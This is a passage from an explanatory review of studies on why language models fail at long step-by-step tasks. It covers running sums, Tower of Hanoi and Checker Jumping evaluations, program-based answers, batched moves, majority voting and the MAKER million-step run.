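Qwen3 models with thinking turned on did not self-condition. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct results, may have weakened its tendency to continue the existing pattern. Alternatively, they suggest, the model may treat each turn as a new start because the software removes the thinking from earlier turns.

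The traces support the second explanation, since the models did not refer back to their earlier answers. A model that ignores the previous total has to add up all the words again, a longer task than the single addition each turn is meant to test. It may therefore avoid self-conditioning by redoing the work, without being any better at ignoring mistakes.

Prompting a model to reason step by step did not have the same effect. Gemma3 models still got worse as the share of errors rose, even when the planted answers came with matching reasoning. Hiding most of the history helped Gemma3 12B, because only the latest total matters in this task. Asking models to check their previous total helped the Gemma3 models early on, but the extra text filled their context windows sooner. The Qwen3 thinking models often made new mistakes while checking.

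The test of thinking models covered only one family, and later research suggests that the protection isn't general. *Contextual Drag* (2026) placed failed reasoning attempts in the context of 11 reasoning models and tested them on eight tasks in math, science, code and puzzles. The failed attempts made later ones worse, most of all in smaller open models and less so in frontier ones. In the Game of 24, where the player combines four numbers to make 24, new solutions stayed structurally close to the wrong ones in the context. These models saw whole failed arguments, which contain much more to imitate than a wrong total.

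Correct earlier moves may also help a model get later ones right. *LEAD*, which gave models the strategy for Checker Jumping, asked GPT-5.2 to predict eight moves at a time. When the first was right, the rest usually were too. The correct first move may have helped, but *LEAD* did not supply it, so some responses may instead have contained better reasoning throughout. Stronger evidence comes from the hardest step in a puzzle with 15 checkers a side. GPT-5.2 got that step right half the time when it started there, but every time when it started two moves earlier.

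### How many steps a model can do in one response

The multi-turn runs resemble a long conversation more than a puzzle answer, which a model writes in a single response. For a closer comparison, Sinha and colleagues put all the words into one turn and searched for the largest number of words that a model could add up with at least 80% accuracy. The last column below shows the error rate per step that this would imply if every step were equally reliable.

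| Model (2025) | Steps at 80% accuracy | Implied error rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,800 steps |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 1 in 1,900 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,700 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |

DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not complete more than six steps without written reasoning, while DeepSeek-R1 completed over 100 with thinking. Much of the performance in this test therefore comes from the reasoning trace, as the theory of transformers would predict for a task with many steps.

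The token limit may have affected GPT-5's score, which was the highest. The researchers allowed thinking models 32,000 tokens per turn and say they made sure this was enough. If that limit applied to GPT-5, though, it had fewer than 15 tokens for each of its 2,176 steps, and writing down a word, its number and the new total could use most of those. GPT-5 might have completed more steps with a higher limit, so its score could partly measure how concisely it writes.

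A model also doesn't have to compute a running sum in order. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that a transformer could in theory look up all the numbers and add them in parallel, using a fixed number of layers. Current models can't do this for more than a few numbers, but a future one might learn to, and its score would then provide little evidence about step-by-step execution. The multi-turn version avoids this because the model doesn't receive the next word until it has answered.

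To make the single-turn test more sequential, the researchers replaced the numbers with two-by-two matrices (grids of four numbers) and asked for their product. The order of multiplication matters for matrices, and computer scientists generally believe that no fixed number of layers can handle chains of every length. The models could not multiply even two matrices without reasoning but did much better with it. However, the steps in this version are no longer equally hard, because the entries gain a digit every one or two multiplications and later steps therefore involve more arithmetic.

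The two ways of adding length also affect models differently. With the total number of words held constant, Qwen3-32B did worse when the words were split into many short turns. Gemma3 12B did best with either very few or very many words per turn. A horizon measured in a conversation therefore can't be converted directly into one for a single long response.

The models in the table are all from 2025, and their developers have since released stronger ones. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) tested two newer frontier models, which it labels Sol and Opus, on a different kind of reasoning problem with an adjustable number of steps. Without tools, each got 3 out of 100 right at a depth of 127. At 255, Sol got one right and Opus none. These scores cover only completed responses, so truncation can't explain them. When the models could write and run code, they solved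 44 of 50 deep problems, counting unfinished responses as failures. The problems differ too much from a running sum to show whether single-turn horizons have grown since 2025, but the newer models still did poorly on long chains without tools.

### What other step-by-step tasks add

Other benchmarks give the model the steps to follow and use more varied operations. *When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (Panda, Kadasi and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models an arithmetic procedure and two starting numbers. Each step adds, subtracts, multiplies or divides earlier results, and the model returns only the final value. As procedures grew from 5 steps to 95, average accuracy fell from 63% to 20%.

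The required answer stayed a single number, so the length of the answer can't explain the decline. Truncation is also unlikely to be the main cause. The models could generate up to 32,768 tokens, and if a response reached that limit without a correct answer, the researchers reran the problem with the longest context the model supported.

Some failures look like early stopping. Panda and colleagues counted the numbered steps in the models' written reasoning and found that failed responses often had fewer than the procedure required. Other failed responses gave an answer too early or gave none. The count probably exaggerates the problem, because a model that merges two steps or labels them differently would also appear to have skipped one. It still shows that models may stop working through a procedure even when they are given every step and have to report only one number.

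Average accuracy fell much more slowly than a constant error rate per step would predict. A score of 63% on five steps implies that each step succeeds about 91% of the time, and at that rate only about 0.02% of 95-step procedures would succeed. The 20% average probably combines models and procedures with very different error rates, with the easier combinations raising it. Six models dropped by more than 55 percentage points, while two started so low that they had little room to fall.

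The steps may also have become harder as the procedures grew. Repeated multiplication can produce very large numbers, and the benchmark deliberately keeps cases such as division by zero. Panda and colleagues found that accuracy declined for every range of starting numbers, but this doesn't show that step 90 is as easy as step 5. Equal difficulty is more plausible in Sinha's task because the running total stays small. After 100 random numbers between −99 and 99, the total is typically in the hundreds.

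How much a step depends on earlier text also affects accuracy. When the procedures could draw on results from up to seven steps back, instead of only the most recent, average accuracy fell by almost 24 percentage points. *The Illusion of Procedural Reasoning* (2025) tested models on finite-state machines, which move between a fixed set of states according to a table of rules. Models did worse when each state had many possible actions than when there were many states with few actions each. Two tasks with the same number of supplied steps can therefore differ in difficulty because the right rule is harder to find in one of them.

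*The Complexity Ceiling Benchmark* (2026) seems to contradict the finding that steps become less reliable in longer runs. It fitted a constant step accuracy to results from three kinds of task, and in two of them this explained more than 90% of the variation. In the third, a Claude model got 86.3% of steps right. At that rate, the chance of getting every step right falls to 50% after 4.7 steps, which matched the depth at which the model's measured accuracy crossed 50%.

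A gradual decline is hard to see in a model that usually fails within five steps. The running-sum models lasted longer and had to keep adding to the same history, so a small change per turn had more time to build up. Therefore, even if a constant rate fits short runs well, that doesn't justify assuming the same rate over hundreds of steps.

### Giving models the algorithm for Apple's puzzles

Shojaee and colleagues ran their own test of execution by adding an algorithm to the usual prompts for Hanoi and Checker Jumping and telling the models they could use it as a scratchpad. They expected this to help, because following a known procedure should take much less computation than discovering one. Accuracy did not improve, and in both puzzles it collapsed at about the same size as it had without the algorithm.

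Sinha and colleagues attribute this kind of failure to execution, not reasoning. They argue that the models must know the plan, because they follow the correct Hanoi procedure for many moves before going wrong. Shojaee and colleagues at Apple regard following logical steps and checking them as part of reasoning, so they see an inability to carry out a supplied algorithm as evidence of a deeper limitation.

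The Hanoi result fits both views. If the models used the algorithm, they probably didn't fail for lack of a plan, but the result doesn't show whether they failed because of slips, long-context degradation or early stopping.

The test could also miss a moderate improvement. Under the constant-rate formula, if the algorithm had cut DeepSeek-R1's errors per move by a third, its score would have risen from 18.2% to about 32% with eight disks and would have been about 10% with nine. Accuracy would still collapse at about the same number of disks, and 25 attempts might not reveal the difference. The position of the first error would be a more sensitive measure, since cutting errors by a third should move it about 50% further into the list of moves.

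A recursive algorithm also leaves more work to the model than a list of words to add does. With ten disks, the model must track up to ten unfinished subproblems as well as the position of every disk. A simpler rule alternates between moving the smallest disk and making the only legal move that doesn't involve it. If accuracy rose with that rule but not with the recursive version, the difficulty would lie in unfolding the recursion. An evaluator could also put the complete move list in the prompt for the model to copy, so that failures could not come from choosing moves.

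The Apple group added Checker Jumping to answer the criticism that models had already memorized the Hanoi algorithm. Checker Jumping appears to be less familiar and has short solutions, so it seems a better test of whether instructions help. But the model still has to search when it follows the backtracking procedure in the prompt, so the result is weak evidence about execution alone.

The prompt in *LEAD* comes closer to supplying a plan. It describes three board patterns that make the puzzle impossible to finish and instructs the model to make any legal move that avoids them. The model doesn't need to search beyond the next position. If the Apple group had used such a rule, a collapse at the same size would have been much stronger evidence that execution was the problem.

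### Removing random sampling

Shojaee and colleagues reran DeepSeek-R1 at temperature zero to test whether unlucky random choices cause long answers to fail. The model collapsed at eight disks in the Tower of Hanoi, where it had sometimes succeeded with sampling, and it did no better on the other puzzles.

A single failure at temperature zero rules out the simplest version of this explanation, in which the most probable token is always right and mistakes come only from unlucky draws. The failure means that at some point choosing the most probable token led to an error, in either the trace or the answer.

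Turning off random sampling does not remove the errors a model makes consistently. Sampling sometimes avoids such an error by picking a better alternative, which could explain why R1 did better with sampling, though the difference could also be due to chance.

Sinha and colleagues saw the same trends when they repeated their multi-turn test at temperature zero, and Panda and colleagues used temperature zero throughout. Accuracy fell with length in both experiments, so the decline does not require random sampling, though sampling may contribute to errors in individual runs.

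### What majority voting adds

In majority voting, a model answers several times and the software keeps the most common answer. This should remove occasional slips but not mistakes the model makes most of the time. Voting can therefore help show whether errors are random or systematic.

Sinha and colleagues tested voting on Gemma3 12B without written reasoning. At each turn, they sampled enough direct answers to use about as many tokens as the model would when reasoning step by step. Voting improved accuracy slightly, but much less than a single chain of thought did, and it did not make the model as reliable as a larger one.

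The comparison at two words per turn was hard for voting, because without reasoning none of the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models could sustain even that many. Voting can't recover the right total if the model rarely produces it, or if it produces the same wrong total more often. So the small gain from voting is good evidence that intermediate steps matter, but weaker evidence about how random the errors are.

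*LEAD* had o4-mini solve Checker Jumping puzzles by making each move in a separate call, with and without voting. With 11 checkers on each side, voting raised the share of puzzles solved from 14% to 76%. With 12, it raised the share only from 0% to 16%, and with 13, neither method solved any. On a few moves in the larger puzzles, o4-mini was wrong more than half the time, and more votes tended to confirm the same mistake. Voting works better on Hanoi, where errors on individual moves are rare.

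These hard moves mostly differed from model to model, so they don't seem to be an unavoidable part of the puzzle. They also limit how well an average error rate describes a run, since a model may be almost perfect on 190 moves of a 195-move solution and still fail nearly every time because of the other five.

Voting on complete answers would be a test that takes less compute for the Apple puzzles. If a model solves 6% of ten-disk puzzles and its errors are random, its incorrect move lists will rarely match each other, but its correct ones will match whenever it takes the standard route. In 25 attempts, it has about a 45% chance of producing the correct list at least twice, which would usually be enough to win the vote. If a wrong list wins, the error is probably systematic.

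## Experiments that ask for a shorter answer

If a model fails to write out a long solution but gives a correct compressed answer to the same puzzle, the length of the solution may have caused the failure. Evaluators have tested this mainly by asking for programs instead of full solutions. The results are hard to interpret because a shorter answer often requires different work as well as less writing.

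### The Lua test

Lawsen ran the best-known experiment of this kind. He asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 to write a function in the programming language Lua that prints the solution to Hanoi with 15 disks. He reports "very high accuracy" for these models, with responses of under 5,000 tokens. Listing all 32,767 moves at ten tokens each would take about 330,000 tokens, or five times the Apple study's budget.

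Lawsen gives no accuracy figure or number of trials, and says in a footnote that he couldn't afford enough trials for a well-powered sample. He also doesn't say whether he ran the functions or only read them. He describes the models as the same ones Apple tested, but only Claude 3.7 Sonnet appears in the Apple results. His result is believable because the function is a standard programming exercise, but "very high" accuracy could mean 19 out of 20 or 4 out of 4.

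The paper began as a joke. In a Bluesky thread, Kellogg (2025) notes that the paper contained legitimate criticisms of the Apple study and quotes Lawsen's later remark that he had intended "obvious satire". Lawsen credits Claude Opus with most of the writing but says he ran the experiments himself. The result could still be true, but someone should repeat the test with proper counts before others rely on it.

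Even with more trials, success with 15 disks would be no more impressive than success with 3, because a recursive Hanoi function takes the number of disks as an input and the same few lines solve the puzzle at either size. The test shows that models can state a procedure that works at sizes where they can't write out the moves, but not that they were following this procedure when their move lists went wrong.

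### Whether a correct program shows understanding

Lawsen takes the programs as a sign of "intact reasoning". The argument for this view is that a program solves the puzzle at every size, unlike a memorized list of moves, which works for only one. A model that writes such a program has therefore stated something general about the puzzle.

Critics reply that the model may have memorized the program. In her blog post *On Illusion of Thinking*, Sukhareva calls this almost certain because solutions are easy to find online. She adds that producing stock code doesn't show whether a model can reason through the moves. She doesn't test for memorization, so the evidence supports only her weaker claim that nobody can rule it out.

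Shojaee and colleagues reject tools for much the same reason. They expect standard programs for their puzzles to be in the training data already, so a model could use one without understanding the problem. They compare this to the Chinese room, a thought experiment in which a person who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following a rule book. They make an exception for problems with no known program, where a model would have to reason to develop one.

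The argument about tools only partly applies to the Lua test, because Lawsen's models wrote a program without running it. A model with a code interpreter can run the program, see the output and copy the moves. *From Proof to Program* (2025) found that access to an interpreter raised final scores by up to 19.3 percentage points but made the written reasoning shallower. The reasoning also became less coherent as models used the tool more often. This supports the Apple group's concern about interpreters, but it doesn't show what a model knows when it writes a program without one.

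"Memorized" is also ambiguous. *Are you Synthesizing or Recalling?* (2026) distinguishes constructing a program from a problem statement, reconstructing a known algorithm, and reciting code. A model that reconstructs an algorithm may express it correctly in a form it has never seen, or get a detail wrong. In one example, four models wrote programs for the same network problem in four languages. One program crashed, one didn't compile, one found the right results but printed them in the wrong order, and one worked. A correct Hanoi function in Lua could come from any of the three processes, but the model works out the solution from the rules only in the first.

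Shojaee and colleagues also ask how a model that can't reliably carry out steps could write complex code. In practice, models often have one ability without the other. *The Imitation Game* (2026), citing earlier research, notes that models that can write complex algorithms routinely fail simple language tasks that require exact handling of symbols. Raju and Netrapalli saw a similar gap when models had to pick numbers from a list to get the largest sum without choosing any two neighbors. The models could easily describe the algorithm, and the prompt included it in detail, but accuracy still fell as the list grew.

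Models can also misjudge what their own programs do. *SolidCoder* (2026) reports that coding systems may confidently approve faulty code when they check a program by imagining its execution. *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models* (2026) found that models can learn to trace programs, including their own, when trained first on step-by-step explanations of real runs and then with reinforcement learning. A correct Lua function is therefore weak evidence that a model could carry out the moves, just as a wrong move list is weak evidence that it doesn't know the procedure.

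Changing the rules so that the standard function fails would give better evidence for either side. For example, an evaluator could forbid disk 4 from ever resting on the middle peg. The puzzle would still have a solution, but the standard function would break the new rule whenever there were five or more disks. If models wrote working programs for many such variations, recall would be a poor explanation for their success. If they kept producing the standard function despite the new rule, the critics would have direct evidence of recall.

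### Programs for unfamiliar puzzles

*PuzzlePlex* (Long, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) compared how well models played puzzles by giving moves and by writing a program to play for them. The 15 puzzles had no published strategies, and the researchers took them from a magazine column or devised them themselves. They sampled 32 programs per puzzle. The table shows some of the scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, for single-player puzzles with no element of chance.

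| Model | Easy: moves | Easy: average program | Easy: best program | Normal: moves | Normal: average program | Normal: best program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.64 | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.25 | 0.43 |
| o4-mini | 0.44 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.32 | 0.52 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.44 | 0.34 | 0.68 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.43 | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.13 | 0.22 | 0.43 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.41 |

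When the researchers asked for a program instead of a list of moves, average scores fell for 8 of the 11 models on the easy puzzles and for 9 on the normal ones. Gemma 3 27B was among the exceptions. The margins of error on the move scores are very large (R1's 0.64 has a margin of ±1.38, wider than the whole scale), so the differences for individual models are unreliable. Still, the results give no sign that asking for a program generally reveals an ability that doesn't show up when models list moves.

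The best programs did much better than the average ones, so the models could sometimes write a good program. But each best program was picked from 32 after grading, while the scores for moves are averages over ten versions of each puzzle. A fair comparison would also pick the best of 32 attempts at giving moves.

Many programs failed for reasons unrelated to the puzzle. Across the benchmark, when R1 wrote programs instead of giving moves, the share of its games that ended in a rule violation fell from 20% to almost none, but 45% ended because the code didn't meet the requirements, contained a syntax error or crashed.

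A program also has to work on every version of a puzzle, while a list of moves has to solve only one, so a model might understand a particular puzzle well enough to solve it without finding a general method. Long and colleagues add that models giving moves can see the state of the game and adjust as they play, which may have helped them further in some puzzles. The lower program scores therefore don't prove that the models failed to understand the rules.

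These puzzles come close to the exception the Apple group allows, since the models probably couldn't recall a ready-made program. But they also differ from Hanoi in ways other than familiarity, and their solutions aren't thousands of moves long. A closer test would use one unfamiliar puzzle at several sizes and ask the same models for both a program and a full solution.

### What other short answers require

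A program is only one way to compress an answer. The alternatives differ in how much of the original work they preserve.

| Format | What it saves | Work that remains | How a model can guess or bypass it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | Writing and carrying out the moves | Turning the rules into a general procedure | Recall stock code, or write a program that tries every possibility |
| Final state | Writing the moves | Tracking the pieces, if the prompt supplies the moves | Copy the goal from the prompt, or look only at each piece's last move |
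| State after move m | Writing the moves up to m and everything after it | Finding the solution and following it as far as m | Use a formula for the position |
| One cell of a grid | Writing the other cells | The deductions that lead to that cell | Guess a common value, or choose among the few that fit |
| Count or checksum | Writing the moves | Sometimes nothing for a count; the whole solution plus arithmetic for a good checksum | Use a formula for the count, or guess if the range is small |
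| Yes or no | Nearly all the writing | Anything from a quick check to a full solution | Guess with a 50% chance, or exploit a pattern in the questions |

Letting a model answer with a program can remove the planning as well as the execution. In River Crossing, the model could write a program that searches the legal moves for a solution. It would then need to understand the rules but wouldn't have to find a plan. Even Hanoi with 15 disks has about 14.3 million legal arrangements, few enough for an ordinary computer to search. An evaluator who wants to know whether the model found a method has to read the program as well as run it.

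Asking for the final state is useless when the prompt already gives the goal, as it does in all four Apple puzzles. It makes more sense when the prompt lists moves and asks where everything ends up. But if each Hanoi move names a disk and its destination, the solver can find each disk's final position from the last move that names it and ignore the rest. Naming only the two pegs in each move makes the solver keep track of which disk is on top.

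Questions about an intermediate state need a single agreed solution. The shortest Hanoi solution is unique, but in Checker Jumping either color can move first, so two correct solutions can differ after the same number of moves. The evaluator would have to specify the first move or accept several answers.

A model may be able to count the moves in a solution without solving the puzzle. In Tower of Hanoi, for example, it can calculate the count from the number of disks. A checksum is harder to get without solving the puzzle, because it is a number calculated from the entire list of moves so that most mistakes change it. But a model can find the right moves and still miscalculate the checksum, and a wrong checksum doesn't show where the mistake occurred.

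In a grid puzzle, the difficulty of a question about a single cell depends heavily on which cell is chosen. Some cells follow immediately from the clues, while others depend on most of the grid. If the cell is chosen at random in Tents, a model that always answers "no tent" would also score well, because most cells don't contain one.

### Asking for one move of a long solution

In the Tower of Hanoi, a formula can replace the work that a short question seems to require. Suppose an evaluator asks which disk moves at step 500 of the shortest solution with nine disks. The answer is a single digit, but writing the first 500 of the solution's 511 moves would take about 5,000 tokens.

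Disk 1, the smallest, moves at every odd step. Disk 2 moves at steps 2, 6, 10 and so on, and disk 3 at steps 4, 12, 20 and so on. In general, the disk's number is one plus the count of zeros at the end of the step number in binary. Step 500 is 111110100 in binary, which ends in two zeros, so disk 3 moves.

A model that knows this rule can answer without following the puzzle. Even without the rule, it can guess well, because disk 1 makes 256 of the 511 moves. If the evaluator picks steps at random, always answering "disk 1" is right about half the time. Picking steps so that each of the nine disks is the answer equally often would reduce that to one in nine.

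Asking for the pegs as well makes guessing harder, but a model can still use the formula. Step 500 is disk 3's 63rd move. With nine disks, disk 3 moves from the first peg to the third, then to the second, then back to the first, and repeats that cycle. Because 63 is a multiple of 3, this move is the last in a cycle and takes the disk from the second peg to the first.

Similar calculations show that after step 500, disk 3 is on the first peg, disk 4 is on the second, and the other seven are on the third. A correct description of all nine disks would be very unlikely to be a guess, but it wouldn't show that the model had followed 500 moves.

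Varying the step number can help distinguish calculation from simulation. Suppose a model's per-move accuracy would give it a 50% chance of completing an eight-disk puzzle. If it simulates the moves, it has about a 76% chance of reaching step 100 without an error, and the chance keeps falling for later steps. Its trace should also get longer as the step number increases. If it uses the formula, its accuracy and trace length should barely depend on the step number.

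Raju and Netrapalli tested execution more directly by giving models the binary rule and asking for the first part of a ten-disk solution. They shuffled the disk labels so that the models couldn't repeat a memorized list. Accuracy still fell as they asked for more moves, even though the number of disks stayed the same.

They attribute the decline to small accumulated errors, since the models didn't have to discover the algorithm. But the rule they describe specifies only which disk to move, so the models may still have had to work out which peg to move it to. The experiment is good evidence that the number of requested moves matters independently of the number of disks, but it can't fully separate slips in writing the moves from mistakes in applying the rule.

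### How yes-or-no questions can mislead

Planning benchmarks often ask about part of a problem rather than request a complete plan. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026) uses 1,040 questions of eight kinds from ACPBench-Hard. These include questions about which actions are possible, what state an action leads to, whether a state is reachable, and whether a plan achieves its goal. The study reports evidence for two distinct planning abilities. A good score on one kind of question may therefore not carry over to another, since checking a supplied plan, for instance, doesn't require finding one.

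Guessing can greatly inflate scores on yes-or-no questions. In *ACPBench* (2024), an earlier version of the benchmark, Mistral 7B averaged about 54% on yes-or-no questions and 29% on multiple-choice questions across 13 planning domains. If each multiple-choice question had four options, both averages were only about four points above chance.

A yes-or-no format can also hide an ability that some models have. *Hob-VL* (2026) tests logical reasoning about images. Some of its questions ask for yes or no, and others ask the model to identify an object. With thinking off or at its minimum, every model scored between 48.5% and 50.6% on the yes-or-no questions, where always giving the same answer would score 50%. On the identification questions, scores ranged from 16.5% to 43.0%, compared with 16.9% for random guessing.

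The contrast was greater when the researchers turned on thinking for one model, GLM. Its score on identification questions in ordinary language rose from 35.0% to 72.1%, but its yes-or-no score rose only from 50.4% to 51.2%. An evaluator using only those yes-or-no questions would have concluded that thinking made almost no difference. When the questions used symbolic notation, thinking helped with both types, raising the yes-or-no score from 48.6% to 63.5%. So the effect of the format depended on the wording as well as on the number of possible answers.

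Evaluators can reduce the effect of guessing by asking several questions about each puzzle. A model that guesses has about a one-in-1,000 chance of answering all ten of ten independent yes-or-no questions correctly. But the questions have to be independent, because a model that correctly places disk 3 on one peg can also rule out the other two.

### Why a short answer may still need a long trace

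Asking for a short answer removes the need to write a long list after the reasoning trace, but the model may still write the same list inside the trace. A model that answers the step-500 question by simulating the moves needs about 5,000 tokens before giving its one-digit answer. It can still make a mistake, run out of tokens or stop early because the simulation is too long. The theoretical results on transformers show that some problems with one-symbol answers need long chains of intermediate results.

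Asking for a program doesn't reliably shorten the trace either. In *PuzzlePlex*, R1 used an average of 9,421 tokens when giving moves and 11,977 when writing programs. Gemini 2.5 Pro's average rose from 12,125 to 14,821, while o4-mini's fell from 4,509 to 1,870. These averages cover different kinds of games, and the programs' token counts varied widely, so they don't measure the effect of the format precisely. They do show that some models didn't produce much less text in total when asked for a compact answer.

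An evaluator needs to record trace length and accuracy for both answer formats on the same puzzle to find out what the format changes. Suppose a model writes a 6,000-token trace in both cases but succeeds only when it has to report one position. It probably fails at writing the final list, especially if the trace already contains the correct moves. If the trace shrinks to 200 tokens for the shorter answer, the model has probably found a shortcut, and its success is only weak evidence that it could have followed the full solution.

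## Experiments that collect the answer a few moves at a time

An evaluator can also collect the full solution in small batches. The evaluator gives the model the current position and asks for the next few moves. Software applies those moves and puts the new position in the next prompt, and this repeats until the model solves the puzzle or makes an illegal move. An eight-disk Hanoi solution collected five moves at a time takes 51 requests, and each answer needs about 50 tokens instead of the 2,550 for the whole list.

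### What batches remove and what they leave

Short batches rule out truncation of a long final answer. They also make early stopping less likely, because the model never has to write hundreds of moves at once. They reduce long-context degradation too, if the software leaves earlier moves out of the prompt.

Slips still accumulate, because an eight-disk solution has 255 moves whether the model writes them in one response or in 51.

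Planning may even become harder. A model that writes the whole solution can follow the recursive procedure from the start, but a model that receives a position from the middle has to work out the next move. In Hanoi, it can find the largest disk that isn't yet on its final peg, determine where the smaller disks must go to clear the way, and repeat this down to disk 1. With ten disks, this can take ten deductions before the model makes a move.

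Batches also give the model more tokens in total, since every request has its own budget. Any improvement in accuracy could therefore come from extra reasoning about each move as well as from the shorter answers.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro on Hanoi

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues collected the moves in batches to test whether output limits had caused the Hanoi collapse. They ran Gemini 2.5 Pro on puzzles with 3 to 10 disks, with ten trials at each size, using Apple's prompts with minor changes. Success fell as they added disks, and from about eight disks on, the runs failed consistently. They concluded that the difficulty lies in the structure of the puzzle, not in the length of the output.

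The result is good evidence that long answers weren't the only cause of failure, but it doesn't rule out accumulated errors. A model that had learned the correct procedure but made an error on 1% of its moves would solve only about 8% of eight-disk puzzles, and it would fail all ten trials about 45% of the time.

The experiment also can't show whether batches helped Gemini. The researchers compared its scores with scores for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 that they estimated by hand from Apple's plots. One-pass runs of Gemini on the same puzzles would have been a better comparison.

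### Two instances taking turns

In a second version, two instances of Gemini took turns proposing moves. They shared a memory, and each one had to infer the current position from its partner's latest moves. This version did worse, and problems began at four disks. In most trials the instances made no illegal moves but went back and forth between positions without reaching the goal.

Four disks require only 15 moves, so output length and a small error rate per move are unlikely to explain the drop. The change in setup probably caused much of it. In the single-instance version, the prompt supplied the position, but the two instances had to reconstruct it and also saw a growing record of unproductive moves. The experiment doesn't show which of these changes was responsible.

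### Why total token use misleads

When a run ends at its first error, the total number of tokens depends heavily on when that error occurs. Suppose a model solves a seven-disk puzzle in 26 requests of 800 tokens each, or 20,800 tokens in total. With nine disks, it uses 1,500 tokens per request but makes an illegal move in the eighth request, so the run ends at 12,000 tokens. The total is 42% lower, although the model wrote nearly twice as much per request.

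Dellibarda Varela and colleagues saw total token use drop at eight or more disks and warned about this problem. They recommend average tokens per request as a steadier measure of effort. But runs that fail early contain only early requests, so if later positions need more thought, the average will be too low for the largest puzzles. An evaluator can avoid this by comparing requests at the same point in the solution.

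Looping, by contrast, raises total token use. Two instances that keep making legal moves can use tokens until the evaluator stops them, and their token use stayed high on puzzles they couldn't solve. The researchers suggest that the instances kept trying because they estimated these puzzles to be solvable. A simpler explanation is that only an illegal move ends a run early, so instances looping through legal moves keep using tokens.

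### Moving disks through a puzzle environment

*Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* compared complete solutions written in one pass with play in a puzzle environment, a program that tracks the position and responds to each move. In the one-pass condition, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without thinking, DeepSeek V3.1 and DeepSeek-R1 attempted puzzles with up to eight disks. No response was truncated under the 30,000-token budget, but accuracy still collapsed, although the thinking models did better than the others.

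For the interactive condition, the researchers connected Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1 to the environment. A model could move a disk or end the game. The environment blocked illegal moves and returned the new position after each action. The model also received the full history of its moves.

Both models failed at smaller puzzle sizes when they worked interactively than when they answered in one pass, and their failures involved loops. With eight disks, a model that returned to an earlier position repeated one of its previous continuations about 40% of the time.

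This is stronger evidence against slips than the Gemini experiment. An illegal move can't end a run if the environment blocks it, and a model can recover from a legal but unhelpful move because the goal in an eight-disk puzzle is never more than 255 moves away. The usual calculation assumes that one error ruins the whole solution, so it doesn't apply here. A model that reliably chose good moves and only occasionally slipped should have recovered and finished.

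However, the prompt did not include a method for choosing moves. The section headed as a solution strategy contained only an instruction to keep moving disks until they reached the goal and then end the game. The only other guidance was a worked example with three disks. The models may therefore have lacked a rule that works from any position, even if they could produce a memorized solution from the starting position.

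The growing history is another possible cause. Models can become less accurate after seeing their own mistakes, so a record full of loops may encourage more looping. Both explanations remain open because the models never see the position without the history.

The researchers also compared the models' choices with those of a perfect player and a random one, on a scale where 0 means identical behavior and 1 means no overlap. As they added disks, the models' choices differed more from both. They took this as a sign that the models followed fixed patterns that suited the larger puzzles less and less.

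Sparse data could explain part of the growing distance from random play. A model that visits a position only once is recorded as choosing one move 100% of the time, which puts it 0.46 away from a random player even if it picked that move at random. The repeated continuations are better evidence of fixed patterns because they come from positions the model visited more than once. The study also ran each condition only once, so the exact size at which interaction began to fail is uncertain.

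### A million moves without an error

MAKER, the system in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, solved Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. For each vote on each move, it made a separate call to GPT-4.1 mini, a small language model that writes no separate reasoning trace.

Each call gave the model the rules, the current position, the previous move and a complete strategy. If the previous move didn't involve disk 1, the smallest disk, the model was to move disk 1 one peg clockwise (from the first peg to the second, the second to the third, or the third to the first). Otherwise, it was to make the only legal move that left disk 1 in place. The model had to return the move and the resulting position.

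This strategy solves the puzzle for any even number of disks and leaves nothing to plan. The model only has to identify the top disks, compare them and copy out the new position correctly, without tracking its progress or the purpose of each move. The prompt also included a three-disk example in which disk 1 moves counterclockwise, as it must with an odd number of disks, so copying the example's direction would have produced errors.

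Before the full run, the researchers tested several models on random moves from the correct solution. The error rate per move stayed roughly constant as they added disks. In the Apple results, by contrast, Claude's implied error rate per move was several times higher with ten disks than with five. The models and strategies differ, but the contrast suggests that extra disks alone don't make each move much harder when the model has a simple rule and a short prompt.

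### How the voting works

For each move, MAKER samples answers until one has k more votes than any other. Two answers count as the same only if both the move and the resulting position match exactly. In the full run, k was 3, so sampling stopped after three answers if they all matched.

Suppose each call is right with probability p, all errors produce the same wrong answer, and the calls are independent. The probability that the right answer wins the vote is then

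p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k).

With p = 0.999, a single call is wrong one time in 1,000. A lead of two votes reduces the error rate to about one in a million, and a lead of three to about one in a billion. The table shows the resulting chance of completing all 1,048,575 moves without an error.

| Error rate per call | No voting (k = 1) | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | Practically 0 | 35% | 99.9% | Nearly 100% |
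| 1 in 100 | Practically 0 | Practically 0 | 34% | 98.9% |
| 1 in 10 | Practically 0 | Practically 0 | Practically 0 | Practically 0 |

GPT-4.1 mini's error rate was around 1 in 1,000 when its responses were short, so a lead of three votes was enough. At that rate, the run needs about 3.1 million votes. A lead of four would make it feasible to solve a puzzle about 1,000 times longer with the same reliability. Even with an error rate of 1 in 10, a lead of eight would give about a 98% chance of success.

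Real errors are not fully independent. At one move in the full run, the software needed 18 votes to reach a decision. Both published wrong answers for that move come from reading the list of disks from the wrong end, which makes disk 14 look like the top disk of a peg. They contain the same illegal move but different resulting positions, so the software counted them as separate candidates. Requiring an exact match can therefore help by splitting the vote between wrong answers.

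### Discarding suspect responses

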